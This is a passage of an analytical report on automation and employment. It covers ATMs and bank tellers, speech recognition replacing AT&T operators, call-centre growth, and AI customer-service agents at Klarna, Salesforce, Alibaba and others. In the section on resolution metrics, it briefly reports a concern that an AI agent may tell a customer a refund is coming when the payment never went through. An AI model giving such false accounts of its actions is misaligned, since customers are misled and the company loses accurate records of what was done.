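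The number of tellers did not rise steadily either. The bankers' association reported 443,000 tellers in 1995, 12% fewer than a decade earlier, which implies about 503,000 in 1985. Econlife reports an increase from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, but its 1985 figure is close to the association's and its 2002 figure matches the government's survey of employers. The two figures may therefore come from different counts, and the increase may hide a fall in between.

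Other research from the 1990s also found that banks were losing jobs. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that banking employment peaked in 1989 and was more than 6% lower by 1996, although the industry's output was growing strongly. Craig's companion study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), found that technology explained the decline only at large banks. In *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, Morisi (1996) thought bank failures and mergers had contributed to the job losses, and that cash machines might have too.

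Most of the recorded growth came later. The employer survey counted 15% more tellers in 2007 than in 2002, when the number of cash machines was levelling off. Banks may have needed several years to respond to cheaper branches, so the delay does not rule out Bessen's mechanism. But the growth could also have come from rising incomes, the removal of most state limits on branching, and the housing boom, which made deposits valuable to banks that wanted to lend.

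Cash machines took over much of the teller's routine work, yet banks still employed hundreds of thousands of tellers decades later, perhaps partly because branches became cheaper to run. But there is no good evidence that the machines created teller jobs on balance, because banks might well have employed more tellers without them.

### Why counts of tellers differ

Oks writes that the US had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010. Other figures for that year are well over 500,000, but both can be right because they measure different things.

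The 332,000 counts only full-time tellers and comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics table based on a monthly survey of households. The same survey found 453,000 tellers in total (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2011). The difference of 121,000 is 27% of the total, which matches the share of tellers who worked part time according to the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, the Bureau's guide for job seekers.

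That guide gives a total of 560,000 jobs, still 107,000 more than the household survey found. The guide relies mainly on employers' reports and counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice, while the household survey counts each person once. But few people can have held two teller jobs, so differences in job titles probably explain more of the gap. A bank may report an employee as a teller when she tells the household survey that she works in customer service.

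| Year | Jobs, mainly from employers | Full-time tellers, from households |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2014 | 520,500 | 284,000 |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 225,000 |
| 2023 | 340,820 | 163,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The household figures come from FRED's *Employed full time*. Most of the employer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and its editions for May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2023. The employer figures for 2010, 2014 and 2025 come from the bureau's employment projections, which use a slightly different method. CUInsight, a news site for credit unions, reports the 2014 figure.

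The two columns show different numbers of tellers but fairly similar declines. The employer count fell by 35% between 2014 and 2023, and the number of full-time tellers fell by 39% between 2014 and 2024. A third series, which Data USA's *Tellers* takes from a Census Bureau survey, fell by 38% over the same decade, from about 398,000 to 248,000.

Oks's claim that Vance was wrong, because the US now has far fewer tellers than when the cash machine was invented, depends on the choice of data series. The US had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, and 339,200 in 2025. Vance may therefore have been narrowly right, although definitions may have changed and the American workforce has roughly doubled since 1970. His claim would have been much harder to defend if he had chosen any year after the mid-1980s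 for comparison.

### Oks's argument about the phone

Oks accepts Bessen's account of the cash machine and argues that it describes only half the history. The machine did some of a teller's tasks inside a branch that otherwise worked as before. Customers kept coming in, and the branch still needed people to sell things to them and to do what the machine could not. As long as banks organised themselves around branches, replacing the teller completely was difficult and not especially worthwhile.

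Phones let customers check balances, pay bills and deposit cheques without visiting a branch. They could deposit a cheque by photographing it, which the Check 21 Act of 2003 had made possible by letting banks process images of cheques instead of the paper. Banks then needed fewer branches and closed some, which eliminated tellers' jobs. Oks calls this the replacement of one "paradigm" by another, or a channel shift in the terms used here.

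He expects AI to follow the same pattern. He argues that companies putting AI into jobs designed for people should expect modest gains and few layoffs, while companies designed around AI from the start could do without many of those jobs.

Oks supports the argument with the timing of the decline. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and the number of full-time tellers halved between 2010 and 2022. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to bank by phone. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

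But branch closures explain only about half of the loss of teller jobs. The number of US bank branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024, according to a Federal Reserve study cited in eSkill's *Bank teller hiring in 2026* (2026). If each remaining branch had kept its tellers, employment would also have fallen by 19%. The Census survey recorded a fall of 38%, so the average branch must have lost nearly a quarter of its tellers.

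Oks could reply that a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers, which probably explains much of the decline since 2010. But machines inside the branch have also kept improving. The August 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* describes video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches, and cash machines that can issue debit cards. Some of the decline may therefore come from ordinary task automation, which Oks says seldom removes the worker.

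The distinction is less sharp than Oks suggests. When a customer photographs a cheque, software does what the teller did, which is automation in the ordinary sense. Depositing a cheque this way differs from using a cash machine mainly in that the customer doesn't need to go anywhere.

Telephone and elevator operators fit his general rule less well. Automatic elevators ran in the same shafts and took passengers to the same floors, but the operators lost their jobs. Telephone companies had to reorganise much more, but callers still reached each other through exchanges. Bessen's distinction between partial and complete automation fits all three jobs better. By about 1950 a machine could do everything an elevator needed an operator for, while a cash machine only ever did part of a teller's job.

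### Other reasons for the decline

The fall in teller jobs may have begun before phones had much effect. The bureau's projections show a drop from 608,000 jobs in 2006 to 560,000 in 2010. Oks says employment was roughly the same in 2010 as in 2007, but that is true of full-time tellers in the household survey. The obvious explanation for the drop is the financial crisis and the recession that followed. Banks had also opened many branches during the boom, and in 2012 the bureau said some areas had "an abundance of banks", so some of the later closures would probably have happened without phones.

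Low interest rates gave banks another reason to close branches. A branch is worth having if the bank earns much more from lending or investing the branch's deposits than it spends collecting them. The Federal Reserve kept short-term rates near zero from the end of 2008 to 2015 and again from 2020 to early 2022. Hannan and Hanweck's estimates imply that a fall in the average return on banks' assets from 6% to 4% would reduce the number of urban branches by about 11%. Their estimates come from a period of higher rates and may not apply to rates near zero. But teller employment stopped falling soon after rates rose in 2022, which fits this explanation.

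Mergers are a weaker explanation. A bank that buys a competitor across the street will usually close one of the two branches. Hannan and Hanweck describe earlier research that found fewer offices per person after mergers between banks with branches in the same postal district, but not when the branches were further apart. Craig found that acquisitions explained very little of the decline in banking jobs in the decade before 1997. Mergers since 2010 may have mattered more, especially if phones made it easier to close a duplicate branch without losing its customers.

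Online banking is a better test of Oks's argument, because it let people bank from home before they had smartphones. A reader's comment on his essay cites a Pew survey in which 44% of Americans banked online in 2005, though the figure probably refers to internet users. The number of tellers was still growing at the time, so giving customers a way to avoid the branch was not enough by itself to reduce teller employment.

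The reader suggests that phones were more convenient and let banks sell to customers through notifications. Cheques may have been just as important. A customer with a home computer could pay bills and move money, but anyone who received a paper cheque usually still had to take it to the bank or put it in a machine. Once a phone could photograph the cheque, customers lost one of their last regular reasons to visit. If this is right, the camera and the 2003 law mattered as much as the iPhone.

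Forecasters had expected customers to move away from traditional branches even earlier. Radecki (1997), in *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described large banks replacing these branches with supermarket counters and telephone centres, and expected jobs to disappear as a result. But the number of tellers grew over the next ten years. Customers could already do much of their banking by telephone in 1997, but evidently still wanted a branch.

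The number of full-time tellers fell fastest during the pandemic, from 241,000 in 2019 to 164,000 in 2022, which was nearly half the loss since 2010. Banks closed lobbies and customers avoided them, and people who had never deposited a cheque by phone had a reason to learn. If the pandemic had only interrupted normal business, most of the jobs should have come back afterwards. The household survey shows a partial recovery to 183,000 in 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the 2025 averages omit October because of a government shutdown and are not strictly comparable with earlier years. The employer count hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

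Channel shift is still the most convincing single explanation for the decline since 2010, because it explains both why branches closed and why fewer customers visited those that stayed open. The pandemic seems to have brought about in three years a change that might otherwise have taken ten, while low interest rates and the excess of branches left from the boom made it cheaper for banks to adapt. Nobody appears to have estimated how much each factor contributed, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross did estimate the effect of dial telephones on operators.

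Customers' choices also narrowed. In 1977, someone who disliked cash machines could go to the counter instead, but after a local branch closed, a customer who disliked the app had to travel further or change banks. Recent use of mobile banking is therefore weaker evidence of what customers prefer than the use of cash machines was.

### Tellers and would-be tellers

No study seems to have followed individual tellers through the closures. The available evidence suggests that banks reduced employment largely by hiring fewer people. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* finds that advertisements for teller jobs fell by almost two-thirds between 2010 and 2024, while the number of jobs fell by considerably less. Telephone companies did much the same when they stopped hiring young women as operators.

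Later cohorts have therefore lost an accessible first office job. Tellers usually need only a high school diploma and about a month's training. Burning Glass finds that only 4% of tellers move into higher-paid roles such as loan officer, so the job has been a less reliable route to promotion than banks' recruiting material implies. People who would once have become telephone operators found growing demand for typists and secretaries. Whether school-leavers today have a comparable alternative depends partly on demand for other customer service work.

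The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of teller jobs to fall by 13%, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035, as more people deposit cheques by phone and each branch needs fewer tellers. It also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or move to other work. Banks as a whole could therefore cut about 4,500 jobs a year, as forecast, without dismissing anyone, although this would be little help to a teller whose branch closes in a town with no other bank.

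Three of the bureau's earlier forecasts for tellers were too high. It expected 13% growth between 2006 and 2016, to about 687,000 jobs, but there were only 520,500 in 2014. In 2012 it forecast 567,300 jobs by 2020, but employers reported 423,570. It later forecast about 480,000 jobs in 2024, but employment was already well below that by 2023. The bureau wrote in 2012 that online and mobile banking would bring fewer customers to the teller's window, but it underestimated how many would stop coming and how soon. Its latest forecast implies a decline of about 1.4% a year, whereas employment fell 3.8% a year between 2011 and 2023.

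## Voice menus, speech recognition and offshore call centres before 2022

Customers entered their requests as numbers on dials, elevator buttons and cash machines, so the machines didn't have to process speech. But in most telephone enquiries, callers explained what they wanted in their own words. From the 1980s companies tried to automate some of these calls, first with keypad menus and then with software that recognised a few spoken words. Over the same decades call centres, where employees answer calls for companies, became a major source of jobs.

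### How touch-tone menus worked

Each key on a touch-tone telephone sends its own pair of tones. A computer at the other end identifies the key from these tones, then plays a recording, looks up a record or transfers the call. In 1986, AT&T introduced a keypad-operated service for banks and airline reservations, according to AT&T Archives (2013).

Menus suited callers who could pick from a short list or type in a number, for example to check a bank balance. Designers usually offered no more than five options per level. A menu with five options at each level can reach 25 destinations in two steps and 125 in three, so choosing one of the 2,000 companies on the New York Stock Exchange would take five steps. Callers also had to guess which of the menu's categories covered their problem.

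In the 1990s about a quarter of American callers either had no touch-tone telephone or had trouble keying in an account number. Companies could not automate these callers' calls with a keypad menu, so the callers had to wait for an employee.

### Recognising a few words

Japan had this problem on a larger scale, since more than 80% of its telephones still had rotary dials in 1981. That year the telephone company NTT opened Anser, a bank enquiry service that callers could speak to. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994), a survey by an AT&T researcher, describes a system that recognised 16 words, the ten digits and six commands. It asked for one number at a time and then read out the balance. By the early 1990s Anser served over 600 banks and handled 360 million calls a year, although only about a quarter of customers chose to use speech.

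Rabiner, in *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, explains the method. The software measured the frequencies in the caller's speech, compared them with a stored model of each word it knew, and chose the best match. A small vocabulary left fewer words to confuse. But long numbers were difficult even with only ten digits to recognise, because one mistake spoils the whole number. If the software gets each digit wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ digits is

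$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

Rabiner thought a credit card system was bound to fail if it got more than 0.5% of digits wrong. Even at 0.5%, about 8% of 16-digit card numbers would contain an error. Anser got 3.5% of words wrong, a rate that would have put errors in about 43% of card numbers.

Names were even harder for software to recognise. In one trial of automated directory enquiries, the software had to find residents in a list of about 25 million. It completed 45% of the calls that it could in principle have handled. It recognised 92% of properly spoken requests in the laboratory but only 75% with real callers.

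### Five words at AT&T

By 1992 only 5% of callers still used an operator to place long-distance calls, according to AT&T, as reported in USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992). Many of them needed the operator to arrange billing, such as for a collect call, which the recipient pays for, or a call charged to a calling card or a third number.

In 1985, AT&T began studying how to automate such calls. Wilpon writes that the system needed just five words: four names for types of call, and "operator" for callers who wanted a person. In 1989, the regional company Ameritech became the first to use speech recognition for part of this work. Its system asked the recipient of a collect call to say yes or no, and completed about 95% of the calls it was eligible to handle.

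AT&T's early trials showed that about 20% of responses contained something besides the required word, such as background noise or a full sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". Most recognisers of the time treated every sound as a word in their vocabulary. In 1990 AT&T developed "wordspotting", which picked out "collect" and ignored the rest. AT&T's system also let callers speak before a recording had finished.

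The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* describes a collect call under the new system. The caller dialled 0 and the number, and a computer asked what type of call it was. If the caller said "collect", the computer asked for the caller's name and recorded it. It then rang the recipient, played back the name and asked whether the recipient would pay. It connected the call if the answer was yes.

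On 3 March 1992 AT&T announced that it would use the system nationwide by early 1994 and cut 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operators. According to Tech Monitor, it would also cut 200 to 400 management jobs and close 31 offices in 21 states. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992) instead reports that AT&T would close 21 of its 31 operator offices. Tech Monitor's version seems more likely, because 18,000 operators in only 31 offices would average about 580 per office, and the Anaheim, California, office was losing only about 150 operators and other employees.

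The announcement came a few weeks before contract talks with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), AT&T's largest union. The union's president, Morton Bahr, accused the company of trying to frighten members by announcing the system before it had finished testing it. Operators began ending calls with "Thank you for using AT&T and a live operator". The union also publicised two operators who had given first-aid instructions to the parents of choking babies. AT&T replied that people in an emergency were far more likely to call 911 or a local operator. It offered the displaced workers other jobs, retraining and up to 104 weeks' severance pay.

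The union did not stop the system. In field trials it completed about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation. By 2000 it was making more than 1.3 billion recognition attempts a year and getting 0.3% of words wrong, and AT&T put the savings at over $300 million a year. If AT&T had cut 6,000 operators, the savings would be about $50,000 a year per job, which is plausible if they include benefits, supervision and office space. The savings are consistent with the upper end of AT&T's planned cuts, but they don't prove that it cut that many jobs because of speech recognition.

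Total job losses can't settle the question either, because AT&T was shrinking for other reasons. Keefe and Batt (1997), in *The United States*, report that it had eliminated nearly 150,000 union jobs, or 60% of its unionised workforce, since a legal settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984. Many of the people in those jobs had never been operators.

AT&T planned to finish the installation nine years after starting its research, whereas Bell took 59 years to convert its local exchanges to dial. Replacing operators on collect calls depended much less on other changes. Callers needed no new telephone or directory, and if the computer could not recognize what a caller said, it could pass the call to one of the remaining operators.

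Changing habits later removed much of the operator work that speech recognition had left. The Day's *Hello?* (2013) reports that Connecticut once had 5,000 to 6,000 operators and had lost half of them by about 2000. Directory enquiries in the state then fell from 118 million to 36 million in three years. Mobile phones and the internet had given people other ways to find a number, much as new ways to bank drew customers away from bank branches.

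### What callers thought

AT&T said that four in five people who used the system in its trials rated it good or excellent, but they did not have to say whether they would have preferred an operator. Bahr thought they would, saying "People don't like to talk to a machine when they need assistance". Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, told the Los Angeles Times that the system would confuse people in everyday use. If a recipient answered "I don't know", the computer might detect "no" and hang up.

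Because callers could get an operator at any point by saying "operator", AT&T's trial results are better evidence that callers accepted automation than the spread of dial telephones was. However, the 95% completion rate covers only calls that were candidates for automation, and it may leave out callers who asked for an operator straight away.

Customers were even more positive about an AT&T service that let them turn on features such as call forwarding by voice. In trials, 84% preferred it to their existing method, and 96% were comfortable speaking to a machine. But the existing method was to remember and dial a code, so the service did not replace a person. Wilpon expected customers to be less patient with machines that replaced employees, because the company got most of the benefit.

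AT&T's experience with keypad menus supports this. When AT&T used a menu to direct callers to operator services, 40% gave up on it and went to an operator. The menu sent 84% of the others to the right place, so it worked for only about half of all callers ($0.6 \times 0.84 \approx 0.50$).

In 1997 AT&T tested a replacement on more than 20,000 customers. It asked "How may I help you?", let callers answer in their own words, and sorted their requests into about 15 topics. It directed about 90% of callers correctly and sent 10% to an operator by mistake. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they do not show how many callers asked for an operator. But together the two sets suggest that many of the 40% were trying to escape the menu and would have accepted a machine that understood them.

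AT&T's menu let callers switch to an employee, so the company could measure how many abandoned it. If a company removes that option, transfers to employees fall to zero even though callers like the menu no better than before. Some will finish the call and others will hang up or ring again, but the company may count all of them as served without an employee. Callers with a billing problem can't take it to a competitor, because only the company that sent the bill can correct it. When customers have no alternative, high use of a machine is very weak evidence that they accept it.

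Companies were more willing to have people answer the phone when they wanted the caller's business. Advanced Telecom Services, a Pennsylvania company, used speech recognition to sell answers to newspaper crosswords, but it added live operators to the automated system that answered calls to its own headquarters. Its marketing director told The Christian Science Monitor that "people enjoyed a real personal approach".

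In *One Ringy-dingy, Two Ringy-dingy, No More Ringy-dingy?* (Social Policy, 2024), an excerpt from her book, Debbie Goldman partly blames regulators and consumer advocates for worse telephone service after 1984. She argues that their focus on lower prices pushed companies to save money on customer service. Goldman was research director of the Communications Workers of America, so she is not neutral, but her argument is reasonable. Customers can compare prices before they sign up, but they usually find out how hard it is to reach a person only when something goes wrong.

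### Why call centres kept hiring

The US government does not count call centres as a separate industry, so their growth since the 1980s is hard to measure. *Resistance in the Digital Workplace* (Goldman, 2021), a doctoral thesis, estimates from official data that they employed about 3.5 million Americans in 2012. The thesis also cites a private research firm's more recent figure of 3.7 million, in almost 40,000 centres. The firm probably counted differently, so the two figures don't show that employment grew. By either figure, call centres employed between 2% and 3% of American workers, more than the makers of cars, aircraft, machinery and steel combined.

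Cheaper calls were one reason for the growth. Keefe and Batt report that long-distance prices fell by 40% between 1982 and 1992, while the volume of calls more than doubled. If the lower price had been the only cause, the elasticity of demand would have been at least

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.6)} \approx 1.4$$

The true figure was probably lower, because the population and incomes grew too. These totals also include calls between friends and relatives. But cheap calls made it practical for a company to serve the whole country by telephone, and each call to a company needed an employee or a machine to answer it. Automatic switching had reduced the labour needed to connect calls and, by making them cheaper, helped create work answering them.

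After the Bell System broke up, its successors also had to compete for customers and explain many more services and prices. Their customer service departments grew while the number of operators continued to fall. Some operators hoped to move into customer service. CWA's *Operators Still a Human Voice in Changing Telecom World* describes nearly 150 of them meeting in Milwaukee to discuss how to present themselves as "customer service professionals".

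Most of what companies spent on toll-free service lines went on staff. Once long-distance calls were cheap and software could send each call to the next free employee, it mattered much less where that employee sat. India and the Philippines had many English speakers who would work for far less than Americans. Goldman's thesis collects these estimates from other researchers and the press:

| Country | Date | Call-centre workers |
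|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | early 2000s | 800,000 |
| Canada | early 2000s | 500,000 |
| India | early 2000s | 500,000 |
| Germany | early 2000s | 400,000 |
| South Africa | early 2000s | 100,000 |
| Philippines | 2012 | 400,000 |
| Philippines | 2015 | 1 million |

The reported increase in the Philippines looks too large for three years. The first figure comes from an academic study and the second from newspapers, which may have counted other outsourced office work. Even so, companies were hiring many people abroad to do work that machines still could not do well. Losing a job this way affected an American employee much as automation would have, but the loss did not show that a machine could do the work. The CWA blocked some outsourcing at Bell Atlantic, one of the regional companies, but failed to do so at AT&T.

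### Harder calls for the people who remained

Machines first took over calls with only a few possible outcomes, such as balance enquiries and requests to accept a collect call. Employees handled the requests that the machines could not. Telephone companies had gone through a similar change earlier, when customers began dialling local calls themselves and the companies wanted women with more experience for the remaining work.

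The share of calls a machine handles can be larger than the share of labour it saves. Suppose a call centre receives 600 routine calls a day that take two minutes each and 400 difficult ones that take eight. Staff spend 4,400 minutes a day on the telephone. If a machine takes every routine call, it handles 60% of the calls but saves only 1,200 minutes, or 27% of the work. The average call that reaches an employee now lasts eight minutes instead of 4.4, and employees no longer get easy calls between difficult ones.

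Victoria Kintzer's job at Bell of Pennsylvania became harder for other reasons. According to Goldman's book, in 1980 she kept customers' records in a filing cabinet and could take a new order and answer a billing question in the same call. By 1994 software sent her one sales call after another, while lower-paid colleagues dealt with bills. She had more products and prices to explain and several computer systems to use, often while starting the next call. The company tracked how long she spent on each call and how many keys she pressed.

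Machines taking the easy calls caused only part of the strain on workers. Competition had also made the products more complicated, and managers had chosen the pace of work and how closely it was monitored. The union treated the rest of the strain as open to bargaining. In 2000, after an 18-day strike, Bell Atlantic's successor, Verizon, agreed to measures to relieve stress.

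## Conversational AI in customer service since 2022

When AT&T tested its "How may I help you?" system in 1997, callers could explain a problem in their own words, but the software only decided where to send the call. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have installed systems that also answer the question and sometimes carry out the request. By 2026 several companies reported that AI handled half to four-fifths of their customer conversations. These percentages measure different things, and most come from companies that sell the software or have publicly promoted their use of it. Field experiments are a better guide to how customers react, although most tested older software than companies use now.

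### How a system handles a request

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her new kettle leaks and she wants her money back. A large language model, which has been trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, classifies her message as a refund request for a faulty item. The system looks up her order in the shop's database, searches the shop's policies for the refund rules, and adds both to the model's input. Without this step, the model would have to rely on its training data, which doesn't include her order and may not include the shop's rules.

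If the rules allow a refund, the system can send an instruction to the payment software, wait for confirmation and tell the customer. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, a glossary entry from a maker of customer service software, distinguishes taking such action from suggesting it to an employee, who then has to carry it out. An AI that acts by itself needs permission to change the company's records, limits on what it may do and a log of what it did. Without permission, it can explain how to get a refund, but an employee has to issue it.

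The system also needs a way to determine when to pass a conversation to a person. Intercom tells software developers that its AI agent, Fin, does this when the customer asks, when a rule set by the company applies, or when the conversation ends without a resolution.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the customer service system that the Chinese retailer Alibaba developed in 2024 for its shopping site Taobao. Software sends unusual problems straight to a person and lets the AI attempt standard ones, using the same decision trees as the staff. Meanwhile, a second program looks for requests the AI can't handle and signs that the customer is frustrated, and alerts a human supervisor, who can also step in without an alert.

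In a telephone system, speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech program reads it aloud (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI in Firms*). Each stage adds a delay, and long pauses disrupt a conversation. Background noise and unfamiliar accents can cause speech recognition errors, and the language model may "hallucinate", giving a fluent but false answer.

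### What a resolution rate counts

An AI system often can't detect whether it has solved a customer's problem, so its resolution rate is partly a guess. Intercom's *Reporting metrics & attributes* counts a conversation as resolved if the customer says the answer helped (a "confirmed" resolution) or leaves without complaining or asking for a person (an "assumed" resolution). Deflection, a looser measure, also includes customers who leave before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one.

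For example, suppose Fin takes part in 1,000 of a company's 2,000 conversations in a month.

| What the customer did | Conversations | Resolved? | Deflected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the answer helped | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Got an answer and left without comment | 350 | Yes | Yes |
| Left after reacting badly to the answer | 60 | No | Yes |
| Left before getting an answer | 40 | No | Yes |
| Went on to an employee | 250 | No | No |

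The company could accurately report a deflection rate of 75% or a resolution rate of 65%. But only 30% of these customers confirmed that the answer helped, and the 650 resolved conversations are about a third of the company's total.

Most of the doubt concerns the 350 customers who left without comment. Some had their answer, while others gave up. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticises rival measures for counting a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves. But the same customer would be an assumed resolution under Fin's own definition.

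Some of these customers try again through another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a discussion on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) points out that Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer sends an email three days later. If a fifth of the 350 emailed later about the same problem, the true resolution rate would be 58%.

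One user who had audited a system with about 2,000 conversations a month replied that there were typically "only a handful" of false resolutions, and mostly blamed the customers for them. Another warned that an AI may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment never went through. Because the customer leaves satisfied, a company would not find the error by reading the conversation and would have to check it against its payment records.

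Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter method, in which a language model checks each resolution before Zendesk bills for it. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* objects that most vendors use their own AI to grade their work and may charge according to the result. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Fin's suggested remedy, a quality score that Fin's own AI produces.

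### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known early claim. According to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the company announced in February 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%. It also said that customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

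The figure of 700 agents is just about possible if each agent handled three or four chats at once. Each would have had about 150 chats a working day, which at 11 minutes a chat comes to more than 27 hours of chat time. Service workers usually handle several chats at once, and Alibaba's workers averaged just over three.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna was mainly changing which people it used, although some news reports presented the recruitment as a retreat from AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the pilot had two freelance agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* says Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" who worked for outside contractors. CX Dive reported that the chatbot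 still handled two-thirds of enquiries.

The assistant's role then grew. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that it did the work of 853 agents (CXM, 2025). *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) describes a mixed approach in July 2026, with AI handling routine requests and people handling complicated or sensitive ones.

These figures also suggest that the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did much less than two-thirds of the work. If it replaced 700 to 850 agents while 2,000 to 3,000 people dealt with everything else, it did between about a fifth and a third of the total. This estimate is rough, because "a few thousand" is vague and some of those people may have answered telephones. But it fits the earlier pattern in call centres, where machines handled the short calls and employees handled the long ones.

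### Job cuts at Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, put its AI product, Agentforce, on its help site in early 2025. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce has reported a 63% resolution rate over 2.6 million conversations. It says it moved hundreds of support engineers to other jobs and left some posts unfilled.

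After just over a year, Agentforce had handled 3 million conversations, but support cases had fallen by only 8%, or about 170,000, according to *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), an admiring commentary on Salesforce. If Agentforce resolved 63% of those conversations, it resolved about 11 for each case in that decline.

Part of the explanation is that Salesforce gained customers, who would have brought more cases. People probably also ask more questions when they can get an instant answer, including questions they would once have looked up or forgotten. This extra demand makes the number of resolved conversations a poor guide to how much work an AI takes from employees.

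An 8% fall in cases doesn't explain a 44% cut in support staff either. If 5,000 people handled 92% of the cases that 9,000 had handled before, each person's caseload would have risen by about 66%. The two figures cover different periods and possibly different teams. Even so, either the remaining cases became much quicker to handle or Salesforce had other reasons for the cuts.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse job cuts within weeks of announcing them. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, half of them because of a new voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union disputed this and took the case to the workplace relations tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia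 reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

The union said that calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer telephones. In August the bank told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" when it declared the 45 jobs redundant. It apologised and let the employees stay, move to another job or leave with a redundancy payment.

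The bank's own figure did not support the cut very well. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls a working day for each of the 45 employees, or an hour and a half of work at ten minutes a call. The bot may have been useful, but it had probably not replaced 45 people. The union's challenge exposed the mistake, and a similar one at a company without a union might never have become public.

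### Other results reported in 2026

Lunar, a Danish online bank, reports one of the highest shares of customer sessions that end without involving a person. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, put the share at 80% in June 2026. *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) reports that 70% of these sessions received the top satisfaction rating in the bank's own survey, a higher share than when people answered everything. The comparison favours the AI because it compares only the sessions the AI could finish with all the sessions people once handled, including the difficult ones.

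In the same month, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin, formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion. Salesforce said Fin had more than 30,000 business customers and an average resolution rate of 76%.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | 2024 and 2025 | two-thirds | Chats or enquiries that AI handled |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | about half | Support conversations that AI handled |
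| Salesforce | undated | 63% | AI conversations that ended in a resolution |
| Lunar | June 2026 | 80% | Customer sessions that ended without a person |
| Fin | June 2026 | 76% | Support volume that AI resolved |

A typical company probably does worse. My AskAI's *What Is a Good AI Resolution Rate?*, a vendor's review of 195 deployments, compares systems that resolve 30% of enquiries with systems that resolve 80% and attributes most of the difference to how well each company set up its system.

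The cosmetics company L'Oréal uses AI to help its employees as well as its customers. Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, but can now type a request. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the time spent on each case has fallen by 64%. This saving would not show up in a resolution rate, because an employee still handles the case.

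### Alibaba's experiment

Alibaba tested its system on 647 randomly chosen service workers in August 2024. It assigned 302 of them to supervise the AI on standard problems and handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the AI. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the test began. The AI was eligible to handle only 5.8% of the chats they analysed.

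Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within seven days. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. They rated the supervisors' other chats 0.09 points higher, apparently because the AI left the supervisors more time to concentrate on them. Because there were many more of these other chats, the average rating across all chats did not change detectably.

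Wang and colleagues then divided the 11,069 chats that the AI began by how they ended, and compared them with similar chats that people handled throughout. Figures in italics are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, and a dash means the study found no significant difference.

| How the chat ended | Share | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −65% | – | −0.86 |
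| Program called a worker: request beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | – | – |
| Program called a worker: customer frustrated | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
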